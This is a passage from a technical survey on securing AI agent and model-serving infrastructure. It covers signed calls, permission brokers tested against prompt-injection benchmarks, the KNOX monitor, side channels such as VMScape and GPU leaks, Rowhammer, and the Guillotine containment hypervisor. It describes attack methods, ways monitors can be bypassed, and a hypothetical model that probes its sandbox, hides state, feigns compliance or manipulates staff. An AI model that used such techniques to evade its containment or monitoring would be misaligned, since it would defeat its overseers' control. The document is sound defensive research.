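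The installer has the advantage of finding calls the program rarely makes. An earlier policy for bison on the OpenBSD operating system, written by watching the program run and editing the result by hand, listed 24 calls, while the installer found 31. Bison needs some of the calls missing from the handmade policy, so that policy could have stopped it while it was working normally.

Each check took about 4,000 processor cycles. This more than quadrupled the running time of `getpid`, which just returns a number, but added only 2.3% to the time taken to write 4,096 bytes. Across ten complete programs, the average slowdown was 1.78% and the largest was 3.24%. These measurements come from a Pentium. Current processors have instructions for the encryption the check uses, so it would probably take fewer cycles today.

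The security tests were more limited. Rajagopalan and colleagues wrote a deliberately flawed program and attacked it. Their attacks gave them an administrator's shell on the ordinary system but failed on the protected one.

They also described attacks that would still work. An attacker can chain together the program's own authenticated calls to do something its author never intended. Because their prototype used one key for everything, an attacker could also borrow calls from other programs on the machine, which they called a Frankenstein attack. They proposed listing in each call's policy the calls that may come immediately before it. The kernel would then reject calls made in an order the original program couldn't produce.

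### Signed hypercalls

The same method can work below the kernel, in a hypervisor. In the related paper *Signed System Calls and Hidden Fingerprints*, Rajagopalan, Baker and colleagues built one prototype by modifying the Linux kernel and another by running unmodified Linux on the Xen hypervisor. Checking calls below the kernel keeps the key safe even if an attacker takes over the kernel.

The example service could use a signed hypercall to update the read-only weights in host memory without restarting the virtual machine. The company's release server could sign a request that specifies the virtual machine, the range of pages and the new permission. The hypervisor would need only the public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The guest's kernel could deliver the request but not widen the range.

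A hijacked guest kernel could still wait for a genuine update and write its own data while the pages are writable. The signed request should therefore include a hash of the new weights, and the hypervisor should check the pages against it after making them read-only again. These defenses depend on the hypervisor, so they don't help against a dishonest cloud company that controls it.

Signing hypercalls from the agent's microVM is useless. The agent may have administrator rights there, which would give whoever controls the agent access to any signing key in the guest's kernel.

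### Pointer authentication and protected interception

Newer Arm processors can compute short authentication codes in hardware. With *pointer authentication*, a single instruction computes a code from a pointer, a second value and a secret key, and stores it in the pointer's unused upper bits. Another instruction checks the code before the program uses the pointer. Programs usually protect return addresses this way, so that an attacker who overwrites one can't redirect the program.

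*SFP* (Schilling, Nasahl and colleagues, 2022) uses these instructions to protect system calls. A protected program keeps a running code in a register and updates it in each block of instructions. If the program has followed a permitted path, the register has a known value at every point. Just before a system call, the program mixes in a 15-bit value that depends on the call's number. The kernel checks the register when the call arrives, mixes in another value at the end, and checks again.

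This catches some attacks that software alone can't carry out. An attacker who disturbs the processor's voltage might flip a bit in the call's number and make the kernel run a different call. The register then doesn't match what that call expects. If the attacker makes the processor skip the call, the kernel's value is missing and a later check fails. A 15-bit value has only 32,768 possibilities, but a failed check ends the program, and each new start uses a new key.

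The method slowed individual system calls by 1.9% and whole programs by 20.6%. Nearly all of the whole-program slowdown comes from tracking the program's path, since protecting the calls added only 1.8%. Schilling and colleagues didn't try to protect the calls' other arguments, so their method covers less of each call than the 2005 design.

Yang and colleagues designed a system in which only a trusted monitor inside the program can make system calls. Rewriting a program so that its calls go to a monitor is fast but easy to bypass, because an attacker can jump to any system call instruction that remains. In one version of their design, the kernel checks a byte in memory to see whether the program may make calls. A protection key lets the untrusted code read that byte but not change it. To make a call, the code has to enter the monitor, which switches the byte, makes the call and switches the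 byte back.

Because the monitor runs inside the same program, it can inspect file names without the delay of switching to another process. It also works without advance knowledge of what the program will do, which matters for code that an agent has just written. But the scan for instructions that change the protection keys must cover that code and any code it generates, and the monitor itself must be free of bugs.

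### Code that no installer has seen

An agent's code is new each time, so no administrator has reviewed it and no installer has processed it. Running the installer automatically on everything the agent writes wouldn't help. Suppose a prompt injection makes the agent write a program that reads the customer's password file and sends it to an attacker. The installer would find the calls that open the file and connect to the attacker's address, write a policy that allows exactly those calls, and sign it. The kernel would then find that every MAC matches and let the program steal the passwords.

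The MACs correctly establish that nobody has changed the program since the installer processed it. An *authentic* request comes unaltered from a source that the receiver recognises, while a *safe* request has acceptable effects. Authenticity is good evidence of safety for a well-tested program like bison, because people trust the code and worry about someone hijacking it, but it is hardly any evidence of safety for agent-generated code.

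Signing the interpreter instead of the script doesn't solve this. A signed copy of Python takes nearly all its file names and network addresses from the script, so the installer would have to leave those arguments unrestricted.

The company therefore needs to base permissions on the customer's task, not on the agent's code. The customer asked for a failing test to be fixed, so the agent has a reason to read the repository and push a change to one branch. The request gives it no reason to read passwords, regardless of how the program that tries to read them was created.

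### A broker that issues permissions

A *broker* outside the sandbox can apply such rules. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes this as letting the model propose an action but not create the authority to carry it out. The Guillotine hypervisor similarly lets the model reach devices only through requests to the hypervisor.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy for Git. Like the gateways described earlier, it adds the real credential outside the sandbox, but it first checks the request, for example to make sure that the agent is pushing to the right branch. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* contains a log from a similar proxy, which let an agent read from GitHub but blocked its request to write a file called `hello_world.py`.

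Signatures are useful when one machine approves a request and another carries it out, or when an agent passes part of its task to another agent. In these cases, the broker issues a signed permission, often called a *capability token*, and a gateway checks it before acting. If the same program approves and carries out the request, it doesn't need to sign anything.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, built a system of this kind. A permission for the example agent might contain these fields:

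| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action | Push |
| Resource | The customer's repository, branch `fix-test` |
| Declared purpose | Repair a test |
| Holder | This agent, in this session |
| Lifetime | 30 seconds |
| Uses | 1 |

The broker issues the signed permission only if the agent passes seven checks. The agent must not be under quarantine, the action must be in a catalogue, and sensitive arguments must come from an acceptable source. The declared purpose must be on a list, and the agent's trust score must be high enough. The agent must also have any permissions that this one depends on, and none that would be dangerous combined with it. The gateway then checks the permission's signature, lifetime, remaining uses and holder, and compares its action and resource with the request.

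The trust score makes it risky for a hijacker to probe the rules. It starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal or suspicious result, so three in a row reduce it to 0.27. The broker cancels all the agent's permissions when the score falls below 0.3.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested their system on two collections of prompt-injection attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. The last column below shows the drop in the success rate on ordinary tasks, in percentage points.

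| Test and model | Successful attacks without it | With it | Ordinary tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 |

Each check took less than 0.2 milliseconds. The results are encouraging, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once and wrote the rules after reading the descriptions of the test tasks. A coding service has to write its rules before it knows what customers will ask for, so it would probably block more legitimate work or allow more attacks.

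### Replayed and stolen permissions

An attacker who records a valid permission may try to use it again. The signature will still be correct, so the gateway has to keep a list of the permissions it has already accepted. Short lifetimes help because the gateway can remove a permission from the list once it expires.

Rajagopalan and colleagues proposed a way to do this with very little memory. The program would store its own state with a MAC, and the kernel would keep only a counter for each program. Whenever the state changed, the kernel would increase the counter and include the new value in a new MAC. An old state would then fail the check because its MAC was made with an earlier counter value.

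A permission can also go out of date before it expires, for example if someone else changes the branch after the broker approves a push. The tokens in *Insuring Every Action* contain a hash of the information used to make the decision. If that information has changed, the executor can't use the token and has to request approval again.

Tokens that expire too soon cause failures. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports 1,950 trials in which agents could delete files using tokens that expired after 300 seconds. No agent deleted a file outside its token's scope. But a few model calls stalled for about ten minutes, and the tokens expired before the agents could use them.

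Theft is harder to deal with. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, tied each token to the identity of the machine or process that received it, so that a thief couldn't use it elsewhere. Their broker resisted 11 kinds of attack and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens they tried, but a stolen token worked when the thief could also present the victim's identity. They treat this as an assumption rather than a flaw. In the example service, however, it's the likely case, because a hijacked program in the agent's microVM has the same identity as the agent. Only the token's scope, lifetime and number of uses then limit the damage.

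Dantuluri and Sundi, whose company sells this kind of product, sign their tokens with a shared secret, so any gateway that can check a token can also forge one. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use public-key signatures for the broker's tokens, so a hijacked gateway can misuse the permissions it receives but can't issue new ones.

When one agent passes work to another, the permission it hands over should never be broader than its own. In the system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, the new permission must cover the same action and resource, allow no more uses, expire no later, and allow fewer further handoffs. The gateway should also count uses by the agent and its helpers against one shared limit. Otherwise, an agent with ten uses could give ten to each of five helpers. *L3M* applies a similar rule to code. A program an agent writes can use only the tokens the agent already has, so an attacker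 who hijacks the agent gains no extra access by having it write a new tool.

### Free arguments and harmful sequences

Permission to push code or send a payment gives little protection if an attacker can choose the details. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao therefore track where sensitive arguments come from. The broker accepts a payment recipient whom the user named, but refuses one whose name appears only in a document the agent read. Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used arguments that the rules didn't cover, or values from fields that nobody had marked as untrusted. Others only needed the model to write a particular reply, without calling a tool.

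Even fixing every argument of a command may not prevent an unwanted result. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a developer who approves the exact command `git commit -m "wip"` in a project with a *hook*, a script that Git runs automatically. When the agent runs the command, the hook adds every changed file to the commit, including one that the developer didn't mean to share.

Wang also built a signed approval that covers the command, the agent, the session and several other fields. It stopped one agent from using another's approval, but it made no significant difference to cases like the Git hook, because all the signed fields were correct. For the example agent, the gateway should inspect the files in the finished commit before pushing it, since the command alone doesn't determine them.

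Finally, a series of permitted calls can do harm that no single call would do. An agent may have good reasons to read a configuration file that contains a password and to push code to a shared repository. If it reads the file and then pushes code, it may publish the password.

A broker can refuse to issue two permissions in the same session if they are dangerous together. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote a program that checks every pair of permissions before the system goes into use. For a customer-service agent with eight permissions, it checked all 28 pairs and confirmed that the agent could never both access sensitive data and send it out. It also found that the agent could never delete a customer's record, because the rules for that permission contradicted each other.

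This works less well for coding, because a coding agent needs to both read private code and send it to the code host. The company has to limit where the code can go instead, and have a person review anything that other people will see. A hijacker who stays within those limits can still submit a bad change for review.

### KNOX

The strictest version of this idea fixes the agent's whole plan in advance. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) presents a system that would let regulators check how an AI agent behaves without seeing its weights. The models and the monitor run in a confidential virtual machine and on a GPU in confidential mode, and attestation lets several regulators check the same evidence independently.

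Before the agent reads anything from outside, a planning model turns the user's request into a *policy manifest*. The manifest lists the tool calls the agent should make, in order, with exact arguments. It also lists the relevant privacy laws, the system calls and file paths the tools need, and the conditions for stopping. A different model, the executor, then does the work and may read untrusted text.

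The monitor compares the hash of each call the executor proposes with the hash of the next call in the manifest, and blocks the proposed call if the hashes differ. A language model judges whether each disclosure of personal data complies with the law. Seccomp, Landlock and resource limits restrict what the tools can do once they start, because the monitor can't observe the system calls a tool makes.

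Every decision goes into an execution record. The monitor computes

*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *i* ‖ *m*ᵢ),

where *m*ᵢ is the hash of entry *i*, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining the values together. Since each value depends on the one before, changing, removing or reordering an entry changes the final value. The processor signs that value along with a hash of the record's structure, so one hardware signature covers the whole record.

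Duddu and colleagues tested this with 400 simulated cases, ten for each of 40 sets of tools such as Gmail and Slack. The tools returned made-up responses. The researchers used three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters in turn as the executor, and arranged the cases into workloads with up to six tasks and six agents. For forbidden actions, they counted only cases in which the model attempted one.

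| Check | Violations blocked | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Planned tool calls | 100% | 100% |
| System calls | 100% | 100% |
| Stopping conditions | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy law, by executor | 82–100% | 90–96% |

The perfect scores mostly show that the software works, because comparing two hashes always gives the right answer if it does. In a separate, more informative test of 100 system-call violations, the monitor alone stopped 74, and adding the operating system's restrictions stopped the rest. The privacy check is the weakest because it relies on a model's judgement, and it missed about 18% of the violations with one executor.

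All four checks together added at most 0.42% to the time the models took, and no single check added more than 0.7%. These figures exclude the judging model's running time and the slowdown from confidential computing. Creating and signing the manifest took about 4.5 milliseconds, while planning the task took at least 4.6 seconds.

A coding agent would struggle under these rules because it can plan to read `README.md` but can't know the exact edit it will make until it has read the file. Duddu and colleagues accept that the monitor will block some harmless actions, because regulators mainly want to know how often an agent departs from its plan. A customer who wants a test repaired would tolerate far fewer blocked actions.

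The processor's signed statement covers the software that the virtual machine started with, but doesn't directly show that the restrictions on system calls were in force for a particular request. Duddu and colleagues suggest adding the installed restrictions to the processor's measurements, but haven't done so yet. They exclude physical attacks from their threat model and acknowledge that information can still leak through timing and shared hardware.

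They also assume that an attacker can change only the outside material that the executor reads, and that the planning model comes from a trusted source. A misaligned planner could put a harmful tool call in the manifest, and the monitor would allow the call and add it to a correctly signed record.

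## Separating cores and caches against leaks that ignore permissions

Page permissions, memory tags and signed calls work by refusing requests. But programs on the same machine compete for caches, branch predictors and memory chips, so one program's speed can often reveal what another is doing. A leak through timing, shared hardware state or physical effects is a *side channel*. If the program holding the secret sends it deliberately, the leak is a *covert channel*.

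Rowhammer, the technique behind the GPUBreach attack, exploits a related weakness in memory chips. A program that reads its own memory fast enough can change bits in memory that belongs to someone else. Both kinds of attack need only the access that the page tables allow.

### How a cache leaks a secret

A cache keeps copies of recently used data close to the processor, so reading from it is faster than reading from memory, and programs can measure the difference. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements on an NVIDIA RTX 3090, where a read takes about 20 nanoseconds from the nearest cache and about 300 from memory.

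Each memory address can go in only a few places in the cache, called a *set*. Suppose an encryption program reads address A when a bit of its key is 0 and address B when the bit is 1. An attacker who shares its cache can learn the bit through a method called *prime+probe*:

1. The attacker fills A's set with the attacker's own data.
2. The encryption program processes one bit of the key.
3. The attacker reads the same data again and times it.
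4. If the read is slow, the encryption program has pushed some of the data out, so it used A and the bit is 0. If the read is fast, the bit is probably 1.

The attacker reads only their own memory, so the MMU has nothing to block. Good encryption libraries avoid the leak by reading the same addresses whatever the key is.

Weights are harder to steal this way. An ordinary model reads all its weights in the same order for every token, so the pattern of reads can reveal the model's size and structure but almost nothing about the value of any weight. A mixture-of-experts model selects its experts based on the text, so its read pattern might reveal something about a customer's conversation.

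### Speculative execution across the hypervisor boundary

Programmers can write code whose memory accesses don't depend on its secrets. *Spectre* attacks get around this by making the processor perform accesses that would not occur if the program ran correctly.

Suppose a hypervisor has a table of 100 entries and checks each index that a guest sends before using it. An attacker in the guest sends valid indexes until the processor's branch predictor expects the check to succeed, then sends an index far outside the table. While the processor waits for the result of the check, it reads the forbidden value and uses it to choose another address to read. The check then fails and the processor discards both results, but the second read has already changed the cache. The attacker times memory reads to find out which address the processor chose, and works out the forbidden value from that.

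In September 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich published VMScape, an attack that uses the branch predictor to cross a virtual machine's boundary. On AMD's Zen processors, the predictor can't distinguish the guest's branches from the host's. A guest can therefore train the predictor and then cause a VM exit, after which the virtual machine monitor runs with the guest's predictions still in place. According to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*, the attack read the memory of an unmodified QEMU process, including disk encryption keys, at 32 bytes per second on a Zen 4 host.

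Linux already cleared the predictor when it switched between programs. This didn't help because the monitor can run after a VM exit without a switch, according to kernel documentation quoted in *Re: CVE-2025-40300 / VMScape* (Solar Designer, 2025). The kernel now flushes the predictor before the monitor runs if the core has just run a guest that might be malicious. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. Some Intel processors are also affected, and Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) points to the same Linux patches. The researchers demonstrated the attack on QEMU, but Firecracker also runs as an ordinary process on top of KVM, so the example's agent hosts need the patch too.

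The Xen hypervisor escaped this attack partly because of where its code runs. Solar Designer quotes Olivier Lambert, who wrote a blog post about it, as explaining that Xen guests send device requests through queues. The software that handles them is therefore less likely to run on the core the guest has just used.

Even the small programs that enforce confidential computing can leak in this way. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes how a malicious guest could train the branch predictor to make the TDX module read outside its permitted memory during speculation. A second flaw let a malicious host attempt a similar attack. An operator who relies on the module has to install Intel's updates and configure the key server to reject older versions.

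### One process with thousands of customers

Cloudflare Workers runs small programs for websites. To start them quickly, it puts thousands of customers' programs in one process and relies on the JavaScript engine to keep them apart. Cloudflare knew this exposed it to Spectre attacks, so it froze the clock while a program was running and watched for suspicious behaviour.

In *Remote-Timer-as-a-Service*, Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues (2026) got past both defences on the production system. Two of the researchers work for Cloudflare, and the team attacked only its own programs. Their attack program used a connection to an outside timer instead of the frozen clock, and repeated and amplified each cache effect until the timer could detect it. They stole a login token from another program in the same process at up to 12 bits per second, with over 99% accuracy. An earlier attack on the same service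 had leaked 2 bits per minute.

The detection system relied on an attack taking many runs, but an attacker could keep a single run going for more than 20 hours, and the traffic to the outside timer made the program look more normal. Cloudflare improved the detection, limited which pointers the JavaScript engine can follow, and gave each customer's memory a protection key. Intel's processors have only 16 such keys, so presumably many customers in a process still share a key. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had used the attack against its customers.

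Each agent in the example has its own microVM, so the agents run in separate processes with separate kernels. A service that ran agent-written JavaScript in a shared process to save 125 milliseconds would be open to the same attack, and anyone might have planted the code that carries it out.

### Leaks between customers of a GPU

NVIDIA's *Multi-Instance GPU* (MIG) feature divides a GPU into partitions, each with its own memory and computing units. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) identifies a part that the partitions still share on the GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU.

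The GH200's hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of the CPU's memory. After 256 reads, the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. The GPU has a limited number of counters, and all the partitions share them. An attacker can therefore check for other users' activity by reading a page 254 times, waiting, and reading it twice more. If the page doesn't move, someone else's activity has probably pushed out its counter.

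This channel carried 8,500 bits per second with 1.5% errors, or 15,500 with about 5%, when a program in another partition cooperated. A second channel measured delays in the driver and could spy on a victim without cooperation. It identified which language model was running with around 90% accuracy. It also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6, although that test used only 20 prompts and one request at a time.

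NVIDIA replied that it doesn't consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack doesn't need a shared NVLink. NVIDIA is right that nobody recovered weights or text, but 8,500 bits per second is far from coarse if someone has already planted a program in the victim's partition. The researchers propose giving each partition its own counters and isolating its use of the driver.

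Giving each customer a whole GPU still leaves some hardware shared. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran an attacker and a victim on separate GPUs in one server, with separate IOMMUs and no NVLink. The attacker's GPU repeatedly read its own buffer in host memory. Those reads slowed when the victim's GPU wrote to many pages, because both GPUs used the same memory controller.

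Most of the slowdown seems to come from the IOMMU looking up addresses in its tables. Turning the IOMMU off removed the signal, but would also remove the protection against devices that copy other users' memory.

Two cooperating programs could send 20 bits per second. A spy without the victim's cooperation could estimate the length of a language model's replies almost perfectly, and could sometimes tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give short refusals. The method failed on about a third of fresh victim processes, when the spy couldn't tell where one reply ended and the next began. It also worked only when the victim kept sending data to host memory at an average of roughly 2 GB per second or more. An ordinary vLLM server that moved parts of its key-value cache to host memory didn't leak in any of four tests. The example model keeps its weights in HBM, so it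 should be a poor target.

### A leak that needs only a customer account

Customers of an inference server can time its replies, even though they can't run code on its GPUs. When two requests begin with the same text, the server can reuse the intermediate results in its key-value cache, and the second request's first token arrives sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) tested vLLM with a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 GPU, where the first token took 22% as long to arrive with cached results as without them.

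The usual inference engines look up cached text by its tokens alone, regardless of who sent it. If customers share the cache, an attacker can guess how someone else's prompt begins, send that text, and see whether the reply comes quickly. The paper cites a 2025 attack that matched other customers' cached prompts to a known list with a success rate of at least 99% on SGLang.

Including the customer's identity in the lookup prevents customers from finding each other's entries. The server must then process the same text again for each customer. The company can probably reduce this repeated work by still sharing the entries for its own standard instructions, which aren't secret from customers in the way other customers' prompts are.

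### Keys before weights

A leak of 1 bit per second reveals a 256-bit key in about four minutes. At the same rate, copying 1 TB of weights would take about 250,000 years. The table applies this calculation to the attacks described so far. The calculation leaves out the time needed to find the secret in memory and correct errors.

| Attack | Rate | 256-bit key | 1 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
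| Reference rate | 1 bit/s | 4.3 minutes | 250,000 years |
| Cloudflare Workers | 12 bit/s | 21 seconds | 21,000 years |
| Between separate GPUs | 20 bit/s | 13 seconds | 13,000 years |
| VMScape | 256 bit/s | 1 second | 990 years |
| Between MIG partitions | 15,500 bit/s | 0.02 seconds | 16 years |

The two GPU attacks reach these rates only if a program on the victim's side helps. To steal the weights, that program would have to run on the inference server and already have access to them. A thief could still benefit from a covert channel, because data that leaves through a neighbour's partition doesn't count towards the server's outbound traffic limit. If the thief first compressed the model to 144 GB, the fastest channel could move it in a little over two years.

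For the example service, the first priority is therefore to protect the keys. The most valuable one decrypts the stored weights, and the loader can limit the risk of leaking it by erasing it right after decryption. If decryption takes 36 seconds, a leak of 1 bit per second reveals only 36 of the key's 256 bits, which leaves far too many to guess. A leak at VMScape's rate would reveal the whole key in that time, so the leak still needs to be fixed even if the loader erases the key. Keys that stay in use, such as those for encrypted connections, are exposed for longer.

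At 17 bits per token, a customer's 1,000-token prompt would leak in 24 minutes at 12 bits per second, and in about a minute at VMScape's rate.

### Rowhammer on processors

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are in rows. Reading one row many thousands of times drains some charge from the rows next to it. The chip refreshes each row every few tens of milliseconds, but if a cell loses enough charge before the next refresh, its bit changes.

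An attacker can't choose freely which bits to change, so they can look for weak cells and try to get something valuable stored there. A page-table entry is a good target because one changed bit can make it point to a different physical page. Read-only permission gives no protection, since the attacker never writes to the affected page.

Modern memory chips detect rows that programs read unusually often and refresh their neighbours early. Attackers read many decoy rows so that the chip misses the important ones. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) worked out how this defence behaves in DDR5, the current type of server memory, and defeated it. According to SecurityWeek, they changed bits on all 15 of the SK Hynix modules they tested. They also used a normal program to gain full control of an ordinary PC in as little as 109 seconds. They tested only SK Hynix chips because each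 design takes a lot of work to reverse-engineer, and they warn against assuming that other manufacturers' chips are safe.

Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack and slowed the computer by 8.4%. Having the chip count the reads of every row is a more lasting solution, because it leaves no gaps for an attacker to exploit with decoys.

### Rowhammer on GPUs and the limits of error correction

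Lin, Qu and Saileshwar were the first to use Rowhammer on a discrete graphics card, an RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. They found only eight bits they could change, but changing the highest bit of one weight's exponent reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to under 0.1%. In the 16-bit format they used, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. With one-byte weights that have a four-bit exponent, the same change would multiply a weight by 256. The five models they attacked were small image classifiers, so the effect on a trillion-parameter language model could be quite different.

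NVIDIA advised its customers to turn on *error-correcting code* (ECC), which also stopped the GPUBreach attack. On these cards, ECC can correct one wrong bit in every 16 bytes and detect two, but three wrong bits can go undetected.

That was enough protection while attackers could change only a few bits. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) changed between 72,000 and 377,000 bits per gigabyte on four workstation GPUs by concentrating more of the reads on the rows that matter. They first counted the changes with ECC off, and found 387 cases where the same 16 bytes had two wrong bits and two cases where they had three.

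With ECC on, the attack crashed an A6000 about once an hour. Recovery can take around 20 minutes in a cloud, so a persistent attacker could keep the GPU offline for more than five hours a day. The GPUThor attack also gave an ordinary program full control of the host, after four days of preparation and a final step of less than two minutes. One version worked with the IOMMU on, using an error that ECC did not detect. Another version needed the IOMMU off and used errors that ECC did detect, which was possible because the GPU kept running for about 10 milliseconds after detection.

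The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that NVIDIA published new guidance on 21 August 2026, and gives 15 November as the release date for the exploit code. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, the guidance recommends using ECC together with the IOMMU, choosing data-centre GPUs where security matters most, and watching for memory errors and unexpected resets. A driver update alone doesn't fix the problem.

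The weights in the example are in HBM. The GPUThor attack changed no bits on the HBM it was tested on, and GPUHammer changed none on an A100, which also uses HBM. These results are reassuring but don't prove that HBM is immune, because its chips have built-in error correction that can hide single errors from a researcher. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the ETH Zurich team as saying that similar correction inside DDR5 chips "does not stop RowHammer".

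Customers of the inference server can't run the required pattern of reads on its GPUs because they can only send text, but an agent with its own GPU can run it there. With GPU passthrough and a working IOMMU, the agent could take over only the guest's kernel, which it already controls if it has administrator rights.

### What the remedies cost

Some remedies stop programs from sharing a component, and others clear it before the next program uses it.

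| Remedy | What it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Flush the branch predictor after a guest runs | VMScape | About 1% |
| One customer per core | Leaks inside the core | Up to half its threads |
| Separate memory controllers | Leaks between GPUs | Unmeasured |
| Separate cache entries for each customer | Guessing prompts | Repeated processing |
| ECC on GDDR6 memory | Most small Rowhammer errors | 6.25% of memory, 3–10% of speed |
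| Refresh DDR5 three times as often | Phoenix | 8.4% |
| Dedicated host | Other customers on the machine | Idle capacity |

Flushing separates programs only when they take turns on a core. Many processors run two threads on a core at once, and both use its caches and predictors. The kernel documentation that Solar Designer quotes therefore calls for extra predictor protection when both threads are in use. The company can also turn off the second thread or give both threads to one customer.

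Cores on the same chip usually still share a large cache and the connection to memory. Song and colleagues found that a victim on the same memory controller slowed the attacker's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds, while a victim on a different controller changed read times by less than one nanosecond. To separate workloads by controller, an operator has to know how the server is wired, because two GPUs in neighbouring slots may or may not share one.

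Song and colleagues also tried hiding the victim's activity by having the victim touch a constant 256 MiB of memory. Even an attacker who retrained on the disguised signal then did no better than chance, but Song and colleagues didn't measure how much this would slow a real service.

A dedicated host runs no other cloud customers' workloads. This adds almost nothing to the cost of the GPU server, because the example model already spreads its weights over all eight GPUs. It doesn't protect against the cloud company, which can attach probes to the memory bus, or against the model's own users, who can time responses to detect each other's cached prompts.

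Dedicated hosts are much more expensive for the agents' machines. A host with 64 cores could run 32 sessions with two cores each, so a customer with one session would leave 97% of it idle. Most customers can instead share a host, as long as every session gets whole cores and the host flushes the predictors between sessions.

### Guillotine's separate cores and memory

The Guillotine proposal takes the idea of not sharing hardware much further. Mickens and colleagues presented it at a 2025 workshop on operating systems as a way to contain an AI model that might threaten humanity. They assume that such a model would study its sandbox for weaknesses and that any leak from the hypervisor would help it.

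An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same cores as its guests, so both leave traces in the same caches and predictors. Guillotine has *model cores*, which run only the model's software once the machine has started, and *hypervisor cores*, which run only the hypervisor. Each group has its own caches and memory. The model cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, so a mistake in a page table could not expose that memory to the model.

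A hypervisor core can use a private link to pause a model core, read and change its registers and memory, run it one instruction at a time, or switch it off. It can also clear the model core's caches and predictors, which a model might otherwise use to hide information for later.

The hypervisor also locks the model cores' executable pages, much as Apple locks its kernel's code. Mickens and colleagues intend this lock to prevent a model from improving itself by adding new code. It would keep the model from adding machine instructions, but if the locked region contained a Python interpreter, the model could still write new programs as data and have the interpreter run them.

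A model core can't operate a device itself and has to send a request to a hypervisor core. Each request goes through a *port*, a permission from the hypervisor to use one particular device. The hypervisor can record every request. The hardware limits how often a model core can interrupt the hypervisor, so that the model can't paralyse it.

Guillotine forbids the usual shortcuts that let a guest operate a device directly, because the hypervisor has to see every exchange.

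Besides the attestation check when the control console loads a model, Guillotine uses a certificate for encrypted connections that tells outside systems it hosts a potentially dangerous model. It also rejects connections from other Guillotine systems so that two models can't work together to improve each other. People would inspect the hardware regularly in case a model had persuaded a technician to alter it.

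### Six isolation levels and seven administrators

The system can move a model between six levels.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal rules |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but the hypervisor can still examine it |
| Offline | Every core loses power, and machinery disconnects the cables |
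| Decapitation | The cables are damaged and need replacing by hand |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment |

Seven administrators control the level. Five must agree to relax it, but three are enough to tighten it. An attacker who has won over four of them can't relax the restrictions or stop the other three from tightening them. However, three mistaken or dishonest administrators could take a service offline and, under the rule as written, could destroy the data centre. A real system would probably need a higher threshold for the last two levels.

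The hypervisor can tighten the level on its own but never relax it. It exchanges regular signals with the control console, and the system goes offline if either stops receiving the other's signals or if the hypervisor has a serious error. These rules put safety ahead of availability, which suits a dangerous experiment better than a commercial service.

### The GPU and the detector

Mickens and colleagues have designed Guillotine but not built it, so there are no measurements of its speed or resistance to attack. Later work gives some support to its main idea of running the model and the hypervisor on separate cores. VMScape depends on the guest and the monitor using the same core. The leak between separate GPUs shows that separate processors aren't enough if they share memory, but Guillotine's two groups of cores mostly don't share it. The model could still time the hypervisor's answers,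 which might reveal something about how the hypervisor works.

A bigger difficulty is that Guillotine separates CPU cores, while language models run mostly on GPUs. Each piece of GPU work would have to go through a port. The vLLM server described earlier submitted work about 185 times for each step of text generation. If a hypervisor core added 10 microseconds to each submission, it would add 1.9 milliseconds to a step that takes at least 16 milliseconds. The server could avoid most of that delay by submitting a whole step at once, but the hypervisor would then have to approve a much larger piece of work, which is harder to check.

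Operating the GPU would also complicate the hypervisor, which Mickens and colleagues want to be simple enough to prove correct mathematically. The hypervisor would need a large GPU driver, the kind of software that the GPUBreach attack exploited to take over a host. The GPU can also copy host memory, so an IOMMU would have to block its access to the hypervisor's memory.

Guillotine also needs a detector to decide when a model is misbehaving. Mickens and colleagues treat this detector as a black box, although it belongs to the trusted computing base. They suggest that it could filter the model's inputs and outputs, or examine and change the model's internal values while it runs, and they expect the best method to depend on the model. If the detector misses a harmful request that looks reasonable, the hypervisor will carry it out. The administrators can still intervene, but only if they notice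 the problem some other way.

Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that they are speculating about systems that didn't exist when they wrote. They argue for starting early because training may fail to make a model safe, and a model may only pretend to comply. They compare the situation to climate change and social media, where people identified the dangers long before acting on them. To get companies to accept the extra cost, they propose that regulators require such hypervisors for the riskiest models and reduce the legal liability of companies that use them properly.

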